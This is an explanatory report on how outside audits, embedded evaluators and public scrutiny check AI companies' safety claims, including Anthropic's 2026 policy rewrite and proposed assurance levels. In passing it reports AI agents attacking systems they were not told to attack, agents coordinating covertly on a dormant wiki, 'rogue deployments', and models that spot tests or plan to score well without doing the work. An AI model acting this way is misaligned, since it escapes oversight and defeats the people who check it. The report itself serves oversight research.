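# External accountability of AI companies: outside audits, independent evaluators and the limits of voluntary promises

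## What outside checks on AI companies are and why they are asked for

An outside check on an AI company is an attempt by people who do not work for it to find out whether its claims about its models and its conduct are true. It may be a test of one model, an audit, a government inspection or a reporter's investigation. People ask for such checks mostly on frontier developers, the companies that build AI models that are among the most capable in existence. In the United States these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counted among the makers of frontier models.

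### Why a company's own account is not enough

A frontier developer knows far more about its models than anyone else. Its staff see how a model develops in training, which tests it fails, and how the company's own engineers use it before outsiders have heard of it. Everyone else sees only the finished product and the company's account of it. The company also benefits if that account is favourable, because customers, investors and legislators read it.

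In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), conceded that although the company's published safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The concession helps his argument for outside evaluators, but it is plainly right. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, explained why the problem can arise without anyone lying: a company's account of an incident is incomplete because an employee decides where it stops.

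In one case from August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It let the nonprofit evaluator METR read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

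Nothing in the public sentence was false, but it would have left readers thinking the company was comfortably short of the threshold, and the private version would not have. The difference mattered to the evaluators' verdict. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

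Publishing everything, the obvious remedy, has real drawbacks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argued that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A company has every reason to argue this, but people who want much tougher oversight accept a good part of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues agree that many details are legitimately confidential, and add that outsiders would often need an expert to interpret them anyway. They propose an approach from finance, where auditors read a company's private books and publish a conclusion that strangers can rely on. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, called the general idea "trust but verify". They found the industry opaque about its data, its safety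 and security practices, its testing before release and its products' effects afterwards.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The evidence so far suggests that Cotra is right, which would mean that outsiders are missing some information because the companies do not have it either. After weeks of unusually deep access, METR's staff wrote in their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain about it.

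### The documents that companies publish

Most checks start from something the company wrote itself, usually a system card, a safety framework or a risk report.

A system card is a document a company publishes with a model to report the model's tests and known risks. The older term, "model card", is still common. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 research paper that based it on warning labels for food and electronics. Modern cards can be detailed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts. But cards tend to leave out information about the training data. When Stanford researchers scored ten major developers on transparency in 2023, the average was 37 out of 100, and no company earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of the data.

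A safety framework is a company's statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a test shows one. It usually sets thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company has promised to take stronger precautions. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has one threshold for AI that automates AI research and another for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic revised both between one risk report and the next. A framework is largely a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires the company to make or keep, and the company can usually rewrite its own thresholds.

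A risk report is a periodic written argument about how much danger a company's models and practices pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe, undiscovered misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The section also lists ways the argument could fail, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

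### Five kinds of check

The risk report is a *self-assessment*, in which the company examines itself and publishes the result. Nobody has better access than the company's own staff, and a list of limitations like Anthropic's is more candid than a press release, but the company chooses which questions to ask and how to answer them.

In an *outside test of one model*, the developer gives an evaluator access to a model, often shortly before release, and the evaluator runs its own tasks. British and American government institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 this way in 2024, though the companies took part by choice. According to the research funder Open Philanthropy, the institutes' test material included LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

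Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes three objections to examining only the finished model. A company may use a model internally long before release, and some of the worst dangers could arise then. The risk also depends heavily on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo has an interest in promoting embedded evaluators because it is preparing to become one, though others made the first two points years earlier.

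Much outside work has been narrower still, with reviewers assessing the reasoning in the company's own risk report, sometimes in an unredacted version. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report of this kind on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review, relied on Anthropic's internal report alone and described the exercise as "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the company's report can find flaws in its arguments, but it is much harder for them to notice facts it leaves out.

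An *audit of the whole company* is meant to catch problems that tests of a released model could miss, such as staff running a more capable, unreleased model with poor monitoring. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards, by auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditors would examine computer security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions, as well as the models.

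In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines how likely a "rogue deployment" was, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. The assessment was at the company level but covered only one of many dangers.

Embedded evaluators are a newer way of getting this kind of access. They work inside the company for a long period and see roughly what an employee sees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI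 companies than to protect people.

*Government supervision* differs from the checks above because the company cannot decline it. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replies that bank supervisors work for the state and are backed by criminal law, while Anthropic could simply dismiss METR. One can accept this distinction without sharing Gyges's low opinion of METR.

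AI companies face some supervision. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on makers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. Compulsory audits would go further, and LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them.

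In *public scrutiny*, journalists, academics, campaigners and ordinary users examine AI companies using whatever they can see from outside. They have no access to confidential material, but they don't need permission. In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to coordinate with one another, and Ball recounts that the public learned of it only after independent researchers found it. Companies sometimes respond to scrutiny. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed inconsistent with its calls for caution, Amodei replied publicly and at length. He defended most of the list and conceded that some of it had been a mistake, in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

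### Who does the checking

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the most often mentioned evaluator. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all American or American-owned. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on biological threats and tests whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.

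Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on how audits should run. The AI Evaluator Forum brings evaluating organisations together to agree on common standards. Large commercial firms have also started to enter the field. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

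The two government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025.

### From the 2023 promises to embedded evaluators

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly through outside experts. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes that November. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and in September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to do so.

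METR ran its four-company pilot in early 2026. On 12 September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been told to attack, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

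## Comparing a company's promises with what it did

AI companies word many of their safety promises so loosely that nobody could prove they had broken them. Anyone checking a promise should start by establishing from the text who must do what and by when, what evidence would show that they did it, and who can change the wording. If any of this is missing, the checker has to supply it, and the company can then fairly dispute the verdict.

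### Turning a promise into a test

In July 2023, seven companies agreed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the companies' safety evaluations, the model's main limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

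The promise is fairly clear about who must do what, but it sets no deadline, so a report published a year after the model's release would arguably count. It also covers only models more powerful than any already on the market, so on a literal reading, a company whose new model was slightly weaker than a rival's did not have to publish a report.

Anthropic later made a narrower promise that is easier to score. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The promise covered Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published that model's report on 10 February 2026.

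| Question | What Anthropic promised | What it did for Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do what? | Anthropic must write a sabotage risk report for any frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5 | Wrote the report | Kept |
| By when? | No date | Published it on 10 February 2026 | No deadline to score |
| What evidence would show it? | None specified | Released a public version, which METR reviewed in March | Better than promised |
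| Who can change the promise? | Not specified | Rewrote its whole safety policy two weeks later | Weak |

Anthropic kept this promise, but it decided for itself which models were "clearly" more capable. If it had decided that Opus 4.6 was not, outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise. A tighter promise would specify the tests that decide whether a model is more capable, and would require the company to publish the report on the day of release and give the public a few weeks' notice before changing the rule.

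Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) is more precise in places. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose any changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight powers. But Anthropic only has to publish the new wording by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

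### What companies promised governments

The White House text contains eight commitments. Besides publishing reports, the companies promised to test their models for dangers such as helping someone make biological weapons, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who find flaws. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model.) They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, to research risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Sixteen companies eventually signed, and Apple was the last, in July 2024.

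The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they have a deadline. Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies would each publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025 (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). The number of signatories later rose to twenty. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

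The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained why in public, so the promise is less absolute than it sounds. Together, the two passages require a company to explain any change but probably don't require it to stop.

The most detailed promises are in the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The Seoul deadline probably contributed to this, although companies could also see that laws requiring frameworks were coming.

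### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for all sixteen signatories, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Even OpenAI lost points for failing to report its flagship model's limitations and suitable uses, which are central to the commitment on public reports.

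The average is hard to interpret, though. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, but half of the sixteen made no audio or image models and had nothing to label. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

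The two people scoring each question also disagreed at first on about a quarter of their answers, partly because the promises were vague. Small differences between companies' scores probably mean little, but large ones are harder to dismiss. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader because it grades safety practices whether or not a company promised them. For the latest edition, from July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. The nine overall scores average about 1.3 on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a D is worth 1. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). Meta got a D+, and the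 Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, with Mistral last on 0.33.

The experts could weigh the evidence in each area as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Those views could easily lower all the grades, but it is less obvious why they would put Anthropic above Google DeepMind, so the ranking is probably more trustworthy than the letter grades.

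A third exercise, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), assessed only the text of the safety frameworks. It scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and that of the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better without inventing new practices, though the standard may be harsh for such a young field.

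These scores rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out journalism and leaks. The Future of Life Institute used news reports and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered, but it concedes that it must assume official reports are truthful. A low score may therefore reflect bad practice or just poor disclosure, and a high one may mean only that a company documents itself well. Public documents rarely show whether a safety team had enough time to finish its tests, or whether an executive overruled it.

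### Missed deadlines, loose wording and promises nobody can check

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a frontier safety framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has named six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are presumably IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI on its devices.

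In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, to publish a framework. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises companies like itself that release their model weights, which lets customers add whatever safeguards they need. This may be a fair complaint about some of the institute's measures, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a framework, since Meta was also releasing models openly when it signed in Seoul and still published one.

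Alibaba and DeepSeek have no framework either, but they broke no promise because they did not sign in Seoul. The index still marks them down. That is reasonable for grading safety, but it makes the grades a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises.

xAI met the basic requirement to publish a framework. In Seoul it had also promised "explicit processes" for what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding. Other companies have a milder form of the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing development.

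Loose wording also lets a company pass one check and fail another on much the same subject. The companies promised the White House that they would "empower" their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues credited only Google and Inflection with doing this, for including safety assessments in their launch preparations and letting the teams block malicious users. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against its executives' wishes. Both judgements may be right, because the companies never said how much power the teams should have.

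Other promises are clear enough, but outsiders cannot check them. The White House signatories promised to guard their model weights, including against their own staff. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of this at eleven of the sixteen companies, and only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The average score was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its figures for individual companies average about 17%.) Some of the eleven may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, and others have few weights of their own to guard, so nobody without inside access can tell which companies are careless.

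Companies have a better record on some promises. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's testing institute examine their models directly. This made them the only two of the sixteen signatories to show that they were sharing non-public information with the government, which all sixteen had promised to work towards. Anthropic has also kept to its new timetable for risk reports so far, publishing one in February 2026 and another in August, close to the six-month limit.

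Checkers can also be too quick to find a breach. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, and a checker might conclude too soon that these dates breach the 30-day comment period in Anthropic's policy. The policy only requires Anthropic to ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and the publication dates do not show when METR received this one.

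### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

The most disputed case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund compare the versions in detail in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and explain that the new policy no longer implies that Anthropic would stop if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

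Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. "Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or has doubled the pace of AI progress. In other circumstances, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

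Anthropic also downgraded its most demanding plans for protecting model weights against theft by hostile states from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and added the risk reports and a published list of safety goals that it calls a roadmap.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some safeguards it had planned might be impossible for one company to build alone.

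Its main argument is that if a careful company pauses and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic learned about the trouble with the tests by trying to follow its own policy, and that is a respectable reason to revise it. Competition is a weaker reason to change the policy, since Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. The first version even had an exception for an extreme emergency involving a reckless rival. The second version widened that exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

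Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They argue that admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow, especially as the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they note that many people had thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

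The critics have the better case on the promise to pause. Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a reputation for having promised something difficult, then withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. The defenders are right that the replacement is more candid and in some ways more useful. No other frontier developer was publishing structured explanations of why it thought its internal models were safe enough to keep using.

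### Telling a reasonable revision from a retreat

Companies need to be able to correct mistakes in their policies. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a fixed safety margin between a model's measured abilities and the next danger threshold. The company found that nobody could measure the margin reliably, so keeping it would have made the policy look rigorous without making anyone safer. In 2024, Anthropic replaced it with a looser requirement.

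Timing is often the best clue that a company changed a rule for reasons other than the ones it gave. If a company loosens a rule just as the rule is about to become a burden, it needs a better explanation than if it had done so a year earlier. Anthropic's record contains several examples. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question were more likely to come from users bypassing a model's safeguards than from employees stealing the model.

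The February 2026 rewrite also removed a requirement that Anthropic might soon have had to meet. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not reached that level but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it abolished the threshold, and with it the duty to make the case, though the new risk reports cover some of the same ground.

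Another test is whether the replacement guards against the same danger as well as the old rule did. The roadmap does not meet this test as a replacement for the promise to pause, because its goals are not binding and Anthropic both sets and grades them. By April it had met two of them. One was to launch some ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than getting results from them. Not every change has loosened the policy. Later in April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

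Anthropic keeps old versions of its promises online, lists the changes and gives reasons for them. For several smaller updates, it also provides a marked-up comparison with the previous text. It lists no comparison for the February rewrite, but it did publish a long explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' promises had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. In those cases, outsiders may have to save dated copies and compare them line by line to find the changes.

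The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges similar to Anthropic's promise to pause, and that some of the four companies now make their pledges depend on what competitors do. If they all adopt this condition, any one of them can lower its standards and so allow the others to do the same, even though the condition can seem prudent for each company alone. Each could then truthfully say that it had kept its promise.

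## Deciding what to examine and how much access is needed

The first decision in checking a frontier developer is whether to examine a model or the company that built it. A model is easier to examine, because an evaluator can test it in a few weeks and knows exactly what the results describe. But many of the questions people most want answered are about the company. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. An evaluator who can only query the finished model cannot establish any of these.

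### Why testing the released model is not enough

Apollo Research's point about internal use applies even to models a company never releases. Engineers may rely on such a model to help build the next one, and internal tools may have wider permissions than the public product. Customers and outside researchers catch some of the faults in released models, but they cannot do this for models used only internally. A thief could also steal an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen, and suspect there are more cases.

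An "abstraction error" occurs when an audit's conclusions are correct for the thing it examined but wrong for the company as a whole. An auditor might approve the flagship product while the company runs a riskier research model internally. Or the company might loosen a filter or add a new tool after the test, so that customers use a system the auditor never examined. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the servers that hold its model weights exposed.

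Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about agents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She said a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better.

The case for examining the whole company is strong, but narrow tests are still useful. If the question is whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen, a specialist with access to that model will probably answer it better than a general auditor with access to everything else. It would be a mistake, though, to treat that answer as an assessment of the whole company.

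### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) is the most detailed proposal for examining a whole company. It defines an audit as both checking the company's claims and measuring its practices against a standard, because a company that claimed very little would easily pass a check of its claims alone.

The standard for an audit could come from the company's own policies, regulations or industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has yet agreed on criteria detailed enough for an audit.

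They want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including a system that pursues the wrong goal and one that is merely unreliable
- information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or chatbots that make self-harm more likely

This is a lot of ground. METR's four-company pilot covered only part of the second category.

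For each category, the auditor would examine the company's computing hardware as well as its models and management. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for how it used its computing power may have trained or run models the auditor does not know about.

The proposal acknowledges a large gap. It is designed for companies that keep their model weights private, and only some of it applies to developers that release them, as Mistral does. Once anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, auditors learn much less about the danger by examining the company's own safeguards.

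### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state an assurance level for every audit, a grade for how much confidence the conclusion deserves. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The dates and costs below are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

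| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, some documents and a few key staff, usually over weeks | Most of what the company says, and everything outside that system | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff from several departments, over months | That the samples are representative and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
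| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers could not foresee | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

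The biggest change comes between the second and third levels, because auditors at the lower two can find mistakes and sloppy work but are unlikely to catch a company that is lying to them. The fourth level is meant to satisfy people who assume the company will cheat if it can, and might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, AAL-1, as the minimum for all frontier AI and the second, AAL-2, as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Their dates for reaching the top two levels depended on heavy investment starting soon after they wrote.

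Real examinations do not fit the grades neatly. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic had at least some of the access of AAL-2, since METR's staff saw extensive confidential data, but it lasted weeks and AAL-2 calls for months. Readers would need to know both the level of access and the duration, and they could not learn both from a single number.

### One claim at all four levels

Suppose a company says, "Our staff did not use this model before we finished its safety tests." The auditor first has to settle what the claim means. A model goes through many versions in training, so the company must say which one it tested. It must also list the tests and say whether a researcher who tried the model for an afternoon was "using" it.

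At AAL-1, the company might give the auditor a signed statement that testing ended on 3 June and internal use began on 10 June, along with a test report dated 3 June. The auditor could check that the documents are consistent and ask the person responsible how approval works. This would catch a careless company whose paperwork contradicted its claim. But the auditor would have no independent evidence of when people started using the model, so it could conclude only that the documents didn't contradict the company's claim.

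An AAL-2 auditor would also get samples of the testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and the checklist that managers signed before approving the model. If the records showed heavy use of the model outside testing on 28 May, the company would have to explain it. Engineers in other departments might remember getting the model in their coding tools before the official date. The auditor could still miss a team outside the sample, or a version the company had listed under another name.

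At AAL-3, the auditor would no longer depend on samples. Continuous monitoring would show which models were running and when, and the auditor could watch managers decide whether to allow internal use. A large team using the model early would be hard to hide. But the auditor would still rely on the monitoring system, and someone who tampered with it could hide the evidence.

AAL-4 is meant to deal with that possibility. Tamper-evident records would be compared with checks on the chips themselves, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn a reward for reporting computing power that the company had not declared. The auditor could then say with some confidence that staff had not used the model early on a secret computing cluster.

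Disproving this claim takes far less evidence than proving it. One reliable log entry from 28 May would disprove it, and even a cheap audit might find one. To prove it, the auditor has to rule out early use everywhere in the company. A company could try to hide disproving evidence by withholding records, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

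### What each kind of access reveals and what it puts at risk

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. These tests can show whether the model will help with a dangerous request and how easily a user can talk it out of refusing, but often not whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Testing this way requires the company to disclose very little, but it may let the company see the questions and train its next model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's tests without permission.

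Access to *unreleased models* lets evaluators find problems while there is still time to fix them. The British and American government institutes have found problems this way, and the developers fixed some of them before release. A version with its safeguards switched off is especially useful because testing it shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, though it would also be very dangerous if malicious people obtained it.

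To keep unreleased models confidential, METR gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs. It also warns staff in its guidance that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information.

In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May others tried to reach METR's internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Stealing a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

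Many models write out *reasoning* before they answer, and the companies in METR's pilot let METR read it in raw form. Even when the answer looks normal, the reasoning might include a remark that the task looks like a test, or a plan to get a good score without doing the work. But the reasoning may not fully describe how the model reached its answer, so finding nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Companies have a commercial reason to keep the reasoning private, because competitors could use it to train their own models.

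*Internal documents* show what the company knew and how it made its decisions. They include incident reports, meeting notes and unredacted risk reports. In one such risk report, Anthropic was less sure about the speed of its research than it had been in public. The documents most useful to an evaluator may also be the ones competitors most want to read. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers".

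This worry is greater when an evaluator works with several companies, because it could accidentally pass secrets from one to another. Companies considering a merger sometimes appoint a "clean team", whose members see the other side's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Evaluators could set up similar teams.

A less obvious drawback of secrecy is that some of the people who know most about a company are less free than others to talk about it. In its confidentiality policy, for example, METR sensibly tells staff to rely only on public information when they comment on AI companies, and to avoid sweeping comparisons except in official publications.

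*Private interviews* can reveal things that nobody wrote down. A checklist might show that the safety team approved a model, while a team member might explain that they had two days to review it. Interviews carry risks for the company, because an employee might reveal a secret unrelated to safety, and for the employee, because a manager might find out who complained. A company can reduce its risk by sending a lawyer to the interview or restricting the topics, but then the evaluator is likely to hear the official version again.

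Finally, *employee-like access* lets evaluators look for things themselves. An evaluator who has to request documents must know or guess that they exist, but one with a staff account can come across a worrying message while looking for something else. However, a careless or dishonest evaluator with this access could do as much damage as an employee.

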